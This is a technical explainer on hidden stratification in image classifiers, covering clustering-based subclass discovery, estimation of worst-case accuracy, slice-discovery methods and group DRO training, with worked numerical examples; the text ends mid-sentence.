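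The number of dimensions may partly explain the low silhouette scores. Suppose that two clusters have centres ten standard deviations apart and the same independent noise in every dimension. In the one dimension that separates them, points are on average 1.1 standard deviations apart within a cluster and 10 apart between clusters, which gives a score of about 0.89. With 2,048 dimensions, noise dominates the distances, which become about 64.0 within a cluster and 64.8 between clusters, and the score falls to 0.01. The clusters are still as easy to separate, because the informative dimension has not changed.

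Real features are not independent noise, so this calculation exaggerates the effect. It still shows why it is unfair to compare the scores of 2,048 unreduced BiT features with those of a single loss component. Sohoni and colleagues suggest that developers with a small subclass-labelled validation set could use it to compare features directly.

### Mislabelled images

A clustering method can group mislabelled images together as if they were a rare subclass. If a few landbirds are labelled "waterbird", they form a small group within the waterbird class with unusual features and a high loss, as real waterbirds on land might. When training gives that group more weight, the network learns to classify landbirds as waterbirds.

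Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on mislabelled data by giving a fixed share of the images in every subclass a wrong superclass label. They also modified GEORGE to discard small clusters. The modified version still improved on ordinary training, by about 3 points of worst-case accuracy on U-MNIST and 4 points of AUROC on ISIC, as long as each superclass had fewer wrong labels than its smallest subclass had images. With more wrong labels than that, errors became difficult to tell from real subclasses.

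They did not run the test on Waterbirds or CelebA, where the smallest subclasses leave little room for error. If 2% of the landbirds in the Waterbirds training set had the label "waterbird", that would add 74 wrong images to a class with only 56 waterbirds on land. In CelebA, mislabelling 1% of the faces that are not blond would produce about as many false blond faces as there are blond men. (The paper gives the share of blond men in the data as 3%, but 1,387 of 162,770 images is 0.9%.)

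Clustering can also help developers find label errors, since they can look at a few images from each cluster instead of the whole collection. If they have a small set of reliably labelled images, almost none of them should fall in a cluster that consists mostly of errors. Sohoni and colleagues also suggest discarding poorly performing clusters that are smaller than the rarest expected subclass. If that expectation is wrong, this could remove the images that the method should protect.

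### Running cost

GEORGE takes two to three times as long as ordinary training, mainly because it trains two networks.

| Dataset | First network | Clustering | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-MNIST | 9 min | 6 min | 10 min |
| ISIC | 31 min | 2 min | 32 min |
| Waterbirds | 90 min | 1 min | 91 min |
| CelebA | 177 min | 17 min | 179 min |

The CelebA times are for four graphics processors, and the other times are for one. Computing silhouette scores takes a lot of computation because it requires the distance between every pair of images in a superclass, or nearly 10 billion pairs for the non-blond CelebA faces. On larger datasets, developers could cluster a random sample, which Sohoni and colleagues say usually does little harm. With BiT features, the clustering stage on CelebA took 46 minutes, but this approach didn't require training a first network.

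Shortening the second round of training saves more time. On Waterbirds and CelebA, this kept over 70% of the improvement in worst-case performance while limiting total time to 1.3 times that of ordinary training.

### Simpler clusters with different weights

A simpler clustering method can work well if training uses the clusters differently. Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, ran k-means on a trained network's features with eight clusters and no search for the best number. They then trained a second network in which every image in cluster *k* had the weight

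ω_k = *L*_k / *N*_k,

where *L*_k is the cluster's current mean loss and *N*_k is its number of images. Multiplying by *N*_k gives the total weight of the cluster, which is just *L*_k. A cluster of 100 images therefore counts as much as one of 10,000 with the same mean loss.

Size mattered more than loss. For hair colour on CelebA, weighting by loss alone raised worst-group accuracy from 41% to 57%, weighting by size alone raised it to 77%, and using both raised it to 83%. Accuracy changed little with four or more clusters. One plausible reason is that every cluster keeps some influence in a weighted average, so a single odd fragment cannot dominate training as easily as it can with group DRO.

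*Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022) also uses k-means, but finds the cluster centres on the validation set and then assigns the training images to them, because the features of training images may be overfitted. This avoids part of the memorisation problem, although a small validation set may contain too few images of a rare subclass to form a cluster.

Features also seem to matter more than the choice of clustering algorithm. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) reports a test that clustered raw pixels with k-means and labelled each cluster by a vote among its images with known groups. The recovered groups were less reliable on more complex image collections, where images with similar pixels may not show similar things.

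### Clustering explanations

*ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) clusters heatmaps that show how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. To make a heatmap, it takes the network's score for the predicted class and passes it back through the layers to the pixels, dividing it at each layer among the neurons in proportion to their contributions. Features can include details that don't affect the prediction, and a heatmap leaves most of these out.

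They made heatmaps for the validation images, then shrank and clustered the heatmaps. Unlike Sohoni and colleagues, they clustered all the classes together and then split each cluster by class label, because this worked better than clustering each class separately. A heatmap that highlights the background may look much the same for a landbird and a waterbird, so pooling the classes gives the algorithm more examples of each pattern.

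Chakraborty and colleagues compared heatmaps with features using the same retraining method. Worst-group accuracy was only about one point higher with heatmaps on Waterbirds and CelebA. The advantage was larger on UrbanCars, a set of artificial images with two spurious features, the background and an object beside the car. When both were unusual for the type of car, accuracy was 63 points below average with feature-based groups and 31 points below with heatmap-based groups. However, heatmaps show where the evidence for a prediction was but not what it looked like, so two subclasses that differ only in the colour or texture of the same region could have similar heatmaps.

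### Clusters and known patient groups

Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, applied clustering to medical images, fitting a Gaussian mixture to all the classes at once. They chose the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = *p* log *N* − 2 log *L*,

where *p* is the number of parameters, *N* is the number of images and *L* is the likelihood of the features under the fitted mixture. Lower is better, so an extra cluster has to improve the fit enough to justify its parameters. Unlike the silhouette score, BIC can select a single cluster.

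On the skin-lesion collection HAM10000, BIC gave seven clusters, and training with three, five or nine tended to give worse results. The number depended on the features as well as the images, since BIC gave five clusters with one pretrained network and ten with another. Because the researchers clustered all the classes together, the clusters partly reflected the diagnosis, and the share of malignant lesions per cluster ranged from 0% to 66%.

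Masroor and colleagues prove that the loss on any patient group is at most the loss on the worst cluster, if the group consists of whole clusters. That condition fails for sex in their own data, where every cluster contains both men and women. A network could do badly on the women in each cluster and well on the men, and the difference would not be visible in the cluster losses.

*Beyond Metadata* compares the clusters in three collections with recorded attributes such as age, image quality and lesion location. The table gives the normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the clusters are unrelated to the attributes and 1 when they match them perfectly.

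| Basis of the groups | Eye photographs | Skin lesions | Chest x-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image features | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| ExMap heatmaps | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Predicted attributes | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.43 |

The last row is for CAPRA, which *Beyond Metadata* proposes. It trains networks to predict named attributes from the image and corrects their probabilities using a small set of images with known attributes. The comparison favours CAPRA because it learns to predict the same attributes that define a good match. A cluster that matches none of them could still be a failing subclass, as the crossed 7s were, but CAPRA could find such a subclass only if someone had named the attribute.

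*ProME* (2026) also relies on some known groups. It infers groups in the training set from the position of each image's features relative to the class means, but it needs validation images with group labels to adjust the final layer and choose among candidate models. It therefore cannot be used unmodified when the subclasses are unknown.

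## Estimating worst-case accuracy without subclass labels

Before retraining a classifier, developers need to know whether it has hidden stratification. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for failing subclasses in a test set: schema completion, error auditing and algorithmic measurement.

### Labels, expert review and algorithms

Schema completion means adding subclasses to the list of labels (the schema) and labelling the test images with them. Developers can then compute worst-case subclass accuracy directly. A professional body could agree the list in advance, so that developers of different products report on the same subclasses. But the method misses any subclass that nobody thought to list, and labelling every variation in disease, anatomy and equipment may be impossible. New treatments and diseases can also make a list obsolete.

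In error auditing, an expert looks through the classifier's predictions for patterns, such as a kind of image that is more common among the errors than the correct answers. The radiologist who noticed the missing chest drains did this, then labelled drains throughout the test set to measure the gap. An audit takes less work than a full schema because only suspicious subclasses need labels, but it depends on what the expert notices. Rare subclasses are easy to overlook. If a test set has ten images of a subclass and the classifier gets half of them wrong, the expert has to spot a pattern in five errors, perhaps among hundreds of others.

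Algorithmic measurement uses a program, usually a clustering method, to search for groups with high error rates. Someone still has to look at each group and decide what its images have in common. The search misses subclasses that do not separate in the features.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple form of clustering on subclasses they had already identified. They ran k-means on the features of each superclass's test images, with two to five clusters. For each number of clusters, they picked the two clusters whose error rates differed most, considering only clusters with more than 100 images each. From these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were farthest apart.

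| Class and subclass | Share of the high-error cluster | Share of the low-error cluster | Share of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax: with a drain | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 carnivores: bears | 36% | 6% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 outdoor scenes: forests | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 household objects: lamps | 28% | 12% | 20% |
| MURA abnormal: metalwork | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| MURA abnormal: degenerative disease | 12% | 8% | 43% |

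A radiologist comparing the two pneumothorax clusters would probably notice the drains. They would learn little from comparing the two MURA clusters, because the contents were so similar. Both MURA clusters also had a far smaller share of degenerative disease than the class as a whole. If the shares are comparable, most degenerative cases were in clusters the procedure did not select.

### Worst-cluster accuracy as an estimate

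To estimate worst-case accuracy, developers assign each test image to one of the clusters found in the training set, compute the accuracy in each cluster and take the lowest, called the worst-cluster accuracy. Sohoni and colleagues compared this estimate with the true worst-case performance of networks trained to minimise average loss. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for ISIC, where it gives AUROC.

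| Dataset | Overall | Worst cluster | True worst subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 76.8 | 63.3 |
| CelebA | 95.7 | 56.7 | 40.3 |
| U-MNIST | 98.2 | 92.3 | 93.9 |
| ISIC | 0.957 | 0.893 | 0.922 without a patch; 0.875 with a biopsy |

The estimate was 13.5 points too high on Waterbirds and 16.4 points too high on CelebA, but it was still low enough that it would have alerted developers to a serious problem. On average across the datasets, the gap between the estimate and true worst-case performance was less than half the gap between overall and true worst-case performance.

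The estimate tends to be too high when a cluster mixes a failing subclass with other images. If a share *p* of the cluster belongs to the failing subclass, then

cluster accuracy = *p* × (accuracy on its failing-subclass images) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy on its other images).

If half of a cluster's images come from a subclass with 40% accuracy and half from one with 98%, the cluster's accuracy is 69%. On Waterbirds, the training cluster that best matched waterbirds on land had a precision of only 0.19. If the classifier had got 96% of the other images in such a cluster right, the estimate of worst-case accuracy would have been about 90%. The actual estimate was lower, probably because clusters on this dataset group images by the classifier's score, so the other images were also hard to classify.

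The make-up of the evaluation set also affects how well worst-cluster accuracy estimates worst-case accuracy. Sohoni and colleagues weighted the Waterbirds images so that rare subclasses counted only as much as in training, and found that worst-cluster accuracy was a more accurate measure without the weights. If half of the waterbirds are on land instead of 5%, and the cluster captures the same fraction of each subclass as before, its precision for waterbirds on land rises from 0.19 to about 0.82.

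The estimate can also be too low. On U-MNIST it was 92.3%, compared with a "true" figure of 93.9%. Sohoni and colleagues attribute the gap to crossed 7s, which are poorly classified. The "true" figure is the lowest accuracy among the ten digits, so it does not count crossed 7s as a separate subclass. The estimate has a margin of error of 2.5 points, so the difference could also be chance.

On ISIC, the verdict on the estimate depends heavily on which subclasses are known. The estimate of 0.893 looks too pessimistic if only the coloured patches are known, because the AUROC for lesions without a patch was 0.922, but it is slightly optimistic for the harder subclass of biopsied lesions.

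Better clusters do not guarantee an exact estimate. On CelebA, the more accurate BiT clusters gave an estimated worst-case accuracy of 33.9%, against the true 40.3%. This was closer than the 56.7% estimate, but too low instead of too high. The best-matching cluster missed some of the blond men, and the ones it captured may have been harder to classify than average.

Clusters based on the classifier's score can produce a low estimate of worst-case accuracy even when there is no hidden stratification. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on every subclass. Within a superclass, the misclassified images are the ones with the lowest scores for the correct class, so a cluster of low-scoring images could consist mostly of errors. The estimate would then be close to zero instead of 90%.

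### Chance in small clusters

Random variation adds an error of its own. An accuracy *a* measured on *n* images has a standard error of

√(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*).

An accuracy of 80% measured on 50 images has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 11 points in either direction. The true accuracy could plausibly be 70% or 90%.

Taking the minimum makes matters worse, because it tends to select a cluster whose measured accuracy is low by chance. If a classifier is truly 90% accurate on each of 20 clusters of 50 images, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 82%. A developer who compared this with the overall 90% would see an eight-point gap where none exists. With 500 images per cluster, the lowest would be about 87%.

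One remedy is to find the worst cluster on half of the images and measure its accuracy on the other half. The second measurement isn't biased downwards by the choice of the worst cluster, but it uses fewer images. With 25 images instead of 50, the margin of error at 80% accuracy grows from 11 percentage points to 16.

Another remedy is to test each cluster for a significant difference, using a stricter threshold when there are many clusters. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted false-alarm probability by the number of tests, so with 20 clusters and an overall level of 5%, each cluster is tested at 0.25%. In the example above, a cluster's measured accuracy would then have to fall to about 77% to count as different from 90%. A cluster with a true accuracy of 80% would measure that low only about three times in ten, so the correction prevents false alarms but causes the test to miss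 many real failures.

### Automated search for failing slices

Researchers call the automatic search for failing subsets "slice discovery" and the subsets "slices" or "blindspots". A slice should be coherent, meaning that its images share something a person can name, and the classifier should do worse on it than on other images.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a method that takes its features from a separate network trained on images paired with text, such as CLIP. It then fits a mixture model that takes account of the classifier's errors. If image *i* has features *z*ᵢ, label *y*ᵢ and predicted class *ŷ*ᵢ, Domino chooses the slices to maximise

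Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(*j*) × p(*z*ᵢ | *j*) × P(*y*ᵢ | *j*)^γ × P(*ŷ*ᵢ | *j*)^γ,

where *j* runs over the slices. With γ = 0, this is an ordinary Gaussian mixture, which groups images only by their features. A large γ groups them mainly by label and prediction, so that all the false positives may end up together even if they look quite different.

Finally, Domino suggests a name for each slice. It averages the features of the slice, subtracts the average features of the slice's most common class, and chooses the phrase whose text features best match the result.

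To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases from photographs, chest x-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case had a real or simulated classifier and at least one known failing slice. The slices were rare, had many wrong labels, or lacked a feature that usually went with the class. Domino identified the slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Among the photographs, it ranked the correct name first for 35% to 41% of slices, depending on their type.

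Domino therefore missed nearly two thirds of the slices, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security. Their main measure was also lenient, since it covers only the ten images that fit a slice best. A method can get those ten right and still give a wrong estimate of the classifier's accuracy on the whole slice. A later paper, *CB-SLICE* (2026), reports the same measure when comparing its method with Domino and GEORGE.

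The best features depended on the cause of the failure. For trained classifiers on photographs, CLIP and BiT features beat the classifier's own by nearly 15 points on the ten-image measure. CLIP's advantage was much smaller when the failure came from a spurious feature, which makes sense because a classifier that relies on such a feature has to represent it. For these slices, sorting the images by label and prediction worked better than Domino's mixture model.

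### How many failures the methods find

A benchmark with one known slice cannot show how many failures a method misses, because the classifier may also fail on slices that nobody has recorded. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, avoided this problem with artificial images of simple shapes. They trained networks to detect squares but mislabelled every training image in one to three chosen blindspots. The networks were almost always wrong inside the blindspots and right about 99% of the time elsewhere, so the list of blindspots was complete.

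The discovery rate is the share of blindspots that a method finds. For the artificial images, a group counted towards a blindspot if at least 80% of the group's images belonged to it, and the blindspot counted as found if those groups together contained at least 80% of its images. Plumb and colleagues also planted blindspots in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, where they lowered both thresholds to 50%.

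| Method | Discovery rate, artificial images | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 |

PlaneSpot, the researchers' own method, clusters a two-dimensional map of the classifier's features together with its confidence. Even PlaneSpot found fewer than half of the blindspots in photographs, despite the easier standard. All four methods did worse when a network had several blindspots, often because they merged two into one group. Most also did worse on narrowly defined blindspots, which are rarer. These methods are therefore hard to apply successfully to a classifier with several rare failing subclasses, where developers most need help.

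The experiment may not reflect natural failures, because a network that has learned wrong labels for "elephants with people" may represent those images differently from images it has failed to learn. Two settings of Spotlight also gave nearly the same average results but differed in which blindspots they found, and a developer who doesn't already know of any blindspots has nothing to tune the settings on.

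Plumb and colleagues also point out a bias in how these methods present failures. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. A search that favours errors might return only the other 10%, and a developer would conclude that the classifier always fails on zebras with people. The group is coherent but unrepresentative, because the classifier's accuracy is 0% on these images and 90% on all images of zebras with people.

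### What people conclude from a slice

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people draw correct conclusions from slices. They showed groups of 20 COCO photographs to 15 computing students, who described where they thought an object detector was failing. Some groups came from Domino or PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the detector's errors. The researchers then looked for other photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points lower than on the object in general.

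Among the 136 descriptions with enough matching photographs, 73% of those for Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had found more of the planted blindspots in COCO than Domino, so a high discovery rate does not ensure that people will interpret the results correctly.

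Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fitted most of a slice's photographs. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot descriptions. Three students described each slice, and all three agreed on only a quarter of the slices. Johnson and colleagues advise users to check a description on further images before acting on it. For example, users could test the classifier on more photographs of zebras with people to see whether it really fails on them.

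*GH-ESD* (2025) builds such a check into the search. It uses a language model to propose kinds of failure, a vision-language model to find matching examples, and a statistical test to see whether errors follow the proposed pattern. It is designed for models that locate and outline objects rather than classify whole images.

### Search in medical images

Bissoto and colleagues found their 15 clusters of chest x-rays with a version of Domino that doesn't use the true labels, so a hospital could assign new patients to the clusters before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis. They found the clusters on the validation set, assigned the test images to them, and compared each cluster with all the other test images using a Bonferroni correction. Accuracy differed significantly in 11 of the 15 clusters and in 8 of 17 groups based on patient and image records. Sensitivity differed in 7 of the clusters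 and 6 of those groups.

Another test of the method used x-rays with two artificial marks, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, added mostly to images of enlarged hearts. The method separated all four combinations without labels for the marks, and the accuracies of the clusters matched those of the true groups, though real subclasses are rarely so distinct.

The size of the gaps depends partly on γ. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, an earlier study of the same approach, performance gaps grew with γ until the clusters began to lose coherence. The researchers chose γ = 10 for chest x-rays and γ = 50 for skin lesions, just before coherence fell sharply.

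The clusters also depend on the features used to find them. When Bissoto and colleagues repeated their search with BiomedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and text, they found similar gaps in different groups. Four of the 15 new clusters were associated with lung disease, compared with none in the earlier search. Another new cluster consisted of older patients, in whom the classifier found only 17% of enlarged hearts. The earlier link with high body mass index disappeared. Running the search with several sets of features would give a fuller list of possible failures.

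### Predicting named attributes with CAPRA

CAPRA, the method that *Beyond Metadata* proposed in July 2026, groups images by predicted attributes such as age, image quality and the direction of the x-ray. It corrects each prediction with the help of a small labelled set. For each possible value *v* of an attribute, the corrected probability is

*q*(*v*) = (1 − λ) × *s*(*v*) + λ × *C*(*v̂*, *v*),

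where *s*(*v*) is the network's own probability after an adjustment for overconfidence, *v̂* is its most likely value, and *C*(*v̂*, *v*) reflects how often the true value is *v* when the network predicts *v̂*. Suppose a network is 95% sure that an image is of poor quality, but only 70% of the images it puts in that category are. With λ = 0.4, the corrected probability is 85%. On eye photographs, most of the benefit came from increasing the labelled set from 2% to 5%.

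CAPRA considers one attribute at a time because combinations of attributes soon have too few images to measure accuracy. Five attributes with three values each give 243 combinations. As a result, failures that affect only one combination may go undetected. An example is the missed enlarged hearts among heavy men in the study by Bissoto and colleagues.

*Beyond Metadata* also supplied CAPRA's groups to five existing training methods on three image collections. Worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, rose in 11. The one fall in worst-group accuracy was on chest x-rays, where adding CAPRA to deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only a network's last layer, lowered it from 77.7% to 74.5% and lowered balanced accuracy from 89.5% to 81.0%. Some of the gains reflect weak baselines. The largest, 39 points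 of balanced accuracy on skin lesions, was over a version of group DRO that had scored only 33.8%.

On eye photographs from a handheld camera that supplied no training images, CAPRA's own classifier had a balanced accuracy of 69.1%, against 66.8% for a simpler version. The simpler version was slightly better on photographs from the original source. Both differences are within the margins of error. On chest x-rays, ExMap's heatmap clusters matched the direction of the x-ray more often than CAPRA's groups did (84.2% against 70.5%).

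The next table shows how large a performance gap each way of grouping the images produced, in percentage points.

| Basis of the groups | Eye photographs | Skin lesions | Chest x-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded attributes | 4.9 | 33.4 | 6.3 |
| Image features | 38.6 | 51.0 | 81.3 |
| ExMap heatmaps | 36.3 | 51.4 | 63.1 |
| CAPRA | 19.0 | 10.8 | 22.5 |

*Beyond Metadata* treats a smaller gap as better, whereas Bissoto and colleagues treat a larger one as a sign of a successful search. Neither reading is reliable, because gathering errors into one group widens the gap and mixing different kinds of image narrows it. CAPRA's gap was larger than the one found with the recorded attributes on eye photographs and chest x-rays, but 23 points smaller on skin lesions, where the groups based on image features gave a closer estimate.

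### One threshold for every subclass

Even a good estimate of performance on a hard subclass does not determine where to set an alarm threshold. On ISIC, the overall AUROC is 0.957, partly because benign lesions with a coloured patch are easy to classify, but it is 0.875 for benign lesions that needed a biopsy.

Suppose that the scores of the malignant lesions and of each benign subclass follow bell curves of equal width, placed to match these values. At a threshold that detects 90% of cancers, about 12% of all benign lesions raise a false alarm, but the rate is about 37% among the benign lesions that were biopsied, which are the ones doctors find hardest. Raising the threshold enough to cut that rate to 12% would also reduce the share of cancers detected to about two thirds.

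Sohoni and colleagues warn that a single threshold would make sensitivity on the biopsied subclass much lower than intended. Strictly, sensitivity is undefined for this subclass, because it is benign and contains no cancers. The warning still holds if the clinic also limits false alarms, as in this example. It would hold directly if cancers that are hard to diagnose by eye also got lower scores than other cancers.

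Bissoto and colleagues' chest x-ray classifier used a threshold of 0.5 for all patients and detected a much smaller share of enlarged hearts in the cluster of heavy men than overall. Its AUROC in that cluster was 0.77, compared with 0.86 overall, so it still usually ranked an enlarged heart above a normal one. A lower threshold for these patients would detect more enlarged hearts but also produce more false alarms.

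Using a separate threshold for each cluster requires a way to assign new images to clusters before their class is known. GEORGE clusters each superclass separately, so it cannot do this without changes, but the version of Domino that doesn't use labels can. Small clusters also make thresholds unreliable, because a sensitivity of 90% measured on 50 positive cases has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients in poorly performing clusters to a specialist, which is possible even when nobody can explain what the images in a cluster have in common.

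## Training against the worst pseudo-subclass

Once every training image has a cluster, GEORGE trains a second network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups. It uses the version of group DRO that Sagawa and colleagues developed in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. For a network with parameters θ, the objective is

min over θ of max over *g* of *L*_g(θ),

where *L*_g(θ) is the mean loss on the training images of group *g*. Because each group has its own mean, a group of 56 images can determine the objective as easily as one of 3,498. The network needs the groups only during training. Afterwards it classifies an image from the pixels alone.

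### The algorithm

The worst group can change from one training step to the next. An earlier algorithm dealt with this by picking out the group with the worst average loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They instead give each group a weight *q*_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and solve

min over θ of max over *q* of *q*₁*L*₁(θ) + … + *q*_m*L*_m(θ),

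where *m* is the number of groups. This is the same problem, because the weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. The algorithm moves the weights towards that group gradually:

1. Pick a group at random, then an image from that group, and compute the loss ℓ on the image.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
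4. Change the parameters to lower the loss on the image, with a step proportional to the group's new weight.

Suppose that four groups start with equal weights, η is 1, and we update all four at once.

| Loss of the group | Factor exp(loss) | Weight after one update | Weight after a second update with the same losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
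| 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

The updates accumulate, so a group's weight depends on the sum of its past losses. When training brings the fourth group's loss down to the level of the others, its weight stays high and falls only once another group has a higher loss. A smaller η makes the weights change more slowly. With η = 0.01, it would take 100 updates at these losses to reach the weights that one update gives with η = 1.

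Sagawa and colleagues proved that if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the parameters, the gap between the algorithm's worst-group loss and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* over *T* steps. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the evidence that the algorithm works for networks is experimental. The extra calculations add less than 5% to the running time.

A simpler method is to fix the weights in advance, for example by sampling every group equally often. In the convex case, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as group DRO, but finding it requires solving the group DRO problem first. In the non-convex case, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues constructed an example with two data points where group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0. In their experiments, equal sampling gave a worst-group accuracy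 of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. The gap was much larger on a language task, where equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training.

### Why group DRO needs regularisation

Group DRO has nothing to improve once a network has memorised its training set, even if the network fails on new images from a rare group. To prevent memorisation, Sagawa and colleagues either trained a ResNet-50 with a much stronger penalty on large weights (1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, instead of the usual 0.0001) or stopped after one pass through the training set. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

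| Dataset and regularisation | Average loss, training set | Average loss, test set | Group DRO, training set | Group DRO, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual penalty | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, usual penalty | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
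| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |

On CelebA with the usual penalty, group DRO did no better than ordinary training. On Waterbirds it was 17 points better, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly. Many solutions fit the training set perfectly, and the group weights may have influenced which one the network reached.

Regularisation made ordinary training less accurate on the rare groups. When a network cannot fit every training image, minimising the average loss lowers accuracy mainly on those groups. Group DRO protects them, and because a regularised network memorises less, most of its accuracy on the training images carries over to new ones. In each regularised setting, the average test accuracy of group DRO was within three points of that of ordinary training.

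The right kind of regularisation depends on the network. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the language model BERT, a stronger penalty did not help, but early stopping raised the worst-group accuracy of group DRO from 66.4% to 77.7%.

### Adjusting for group size

Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalise less well. On Waterbirds, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a term to each group's loss that is larger for smaller groups:

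min over θ of max over *g* of [*L*_g(θ) + *C*/√*n*_g],

where *n*_g is the number of training images in the group and *C* is a constant that developers choose. With *C* = 2, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. If training makes the two adjusted losses equal, the mean training loss on waterbirds on land is 0.23 lower than on landbirds on land, which leaves room for a larger rise on new images.

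The term does not depend on the parameters, so it affects training only through the group weights. In ordinary training, it would have no effect because it would only add a constant to the average loss. On Waterbirds, adding the term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the groups differed less in how well they generalised, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. If *C* is too high, the small groups gain at the expense of the large ones, as happened on Waterbirds with *C* = 4.

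### Using clusters as groups

Sohoni and colleagues use the same algorithm for Waterbirds, CelebA and U-MNIST, but with clusters in place of the true groups. On ISIC, where they measure performance by AUROC, they compute a loss for each benign cluster together with all the malignant images, and minimise the highest of these losses.

For Waterbirds and CelebA, GEORGE used the penalty and the constant *C* from Sagawa and colleagues, who chose *C* by worst-group accuracy on validation images with known groups. GEORGE used no subclass labels, but its settings on these two datasets benefited from them indirectly. A developer with a new dataset would have to choose the settings by worst-cluster accuracy.

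Clustering also changes the size adjustment. The cluster that best matched waterbirds on land held roughly 270 images, so with *C* = 2 its adjustment is about 0.12, less than half of what the 56 waterbirds on land would get as their own group.

A low loss on a cluster does not guarantee a low loss on the subclass inside it. The following bound is a calculation made here, not a published result. Suppose that a subclass makes up a share *p* of a cluster with mean loss *L*. Then

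*L* = *p* × (mean loss on the subclass's images) + (1 − *p*) × (mean loss on the other images).

Losses are never negative, so the first term is at most *L*, and the mean loss on the subclass's images in the cluster is at most *L*/*p*. The next table gives this bound for a cluster with a mean loss of 0.2.

| Cluster | Share *p* | Bound on the subclass's loss | Bound when *L* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
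| Waterbirds on land | 0.19 | 5.3*L* | 1.05 |
| Blond men, with BiT features | 0.93 | 1.08*L* | 0.22 |

A loss of 1.05 on an image means the network gives the correct class a probability of 35%, so it could still be misclassifying most of the waterbirds on land. A loss of 0.22 corresponds to a probability of 81%.

The bound covers only subclass members in the cluster. About a third of the blond men were outside the cluster found with BiT features. If those men were all in one cluster with the rest of the blond faces, they would make up about 2% of it, and the bound on their loss would be about 50*L*.

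Training can help even when the bound is this loose. The subclass's loss reaches *L*/*p* only if every other image in the cluster has zero loss, which is unlikely on Waterbirds because those images were also hard to classify. Giving the cluster more weight also gives the subclass more weight. If group DRO gives half of the total weight to a cluster in which waterbirds on land make up 19%, their weight rises from 1.2% to 9.5%. Training on the other images in the cluster may help too. A waterbird that gets a low score despite its water background may have a background that is hard to recognise, and learning to classify it could mean learning more about the bird.

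Sagawa and colleagues found evidence that approximate groups can be enough. On CelebA, they replaced the gender annotation with "wearing lipstick" and added four distracting attributes, such as glasses and smiling, which combined with hair colour to give 64 groups. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the right groups and 37.8% for ordinary training. This shows that group DRO tolerates superfluous groups and a good substitute attribute, but lipstick is closely related to gender in these photographs, and clusters can match the true subclasses much less accurately.

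### Estimating a subclass's loss with soft assignments

Where two subclasses overlap in feature space, some images cannot be matched to their subclass, even with unlimited data. Assigning every image to a single cluster can therefore give wrong estimates of the subclass losses. For example, suppose two equally common subclasses have mean losses of 1.0 and 0.2, and a random 20% of each ends up in the other's cluster. The first cluster then has a mean loss of 0.84 instead of 1.0.

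Sohoni and colleagues show how to avoid this error with soft assignments, in which an image counts partly towards several subclasses. For an image *x* and a subclass *c* of superclass S(*c*), the weight is

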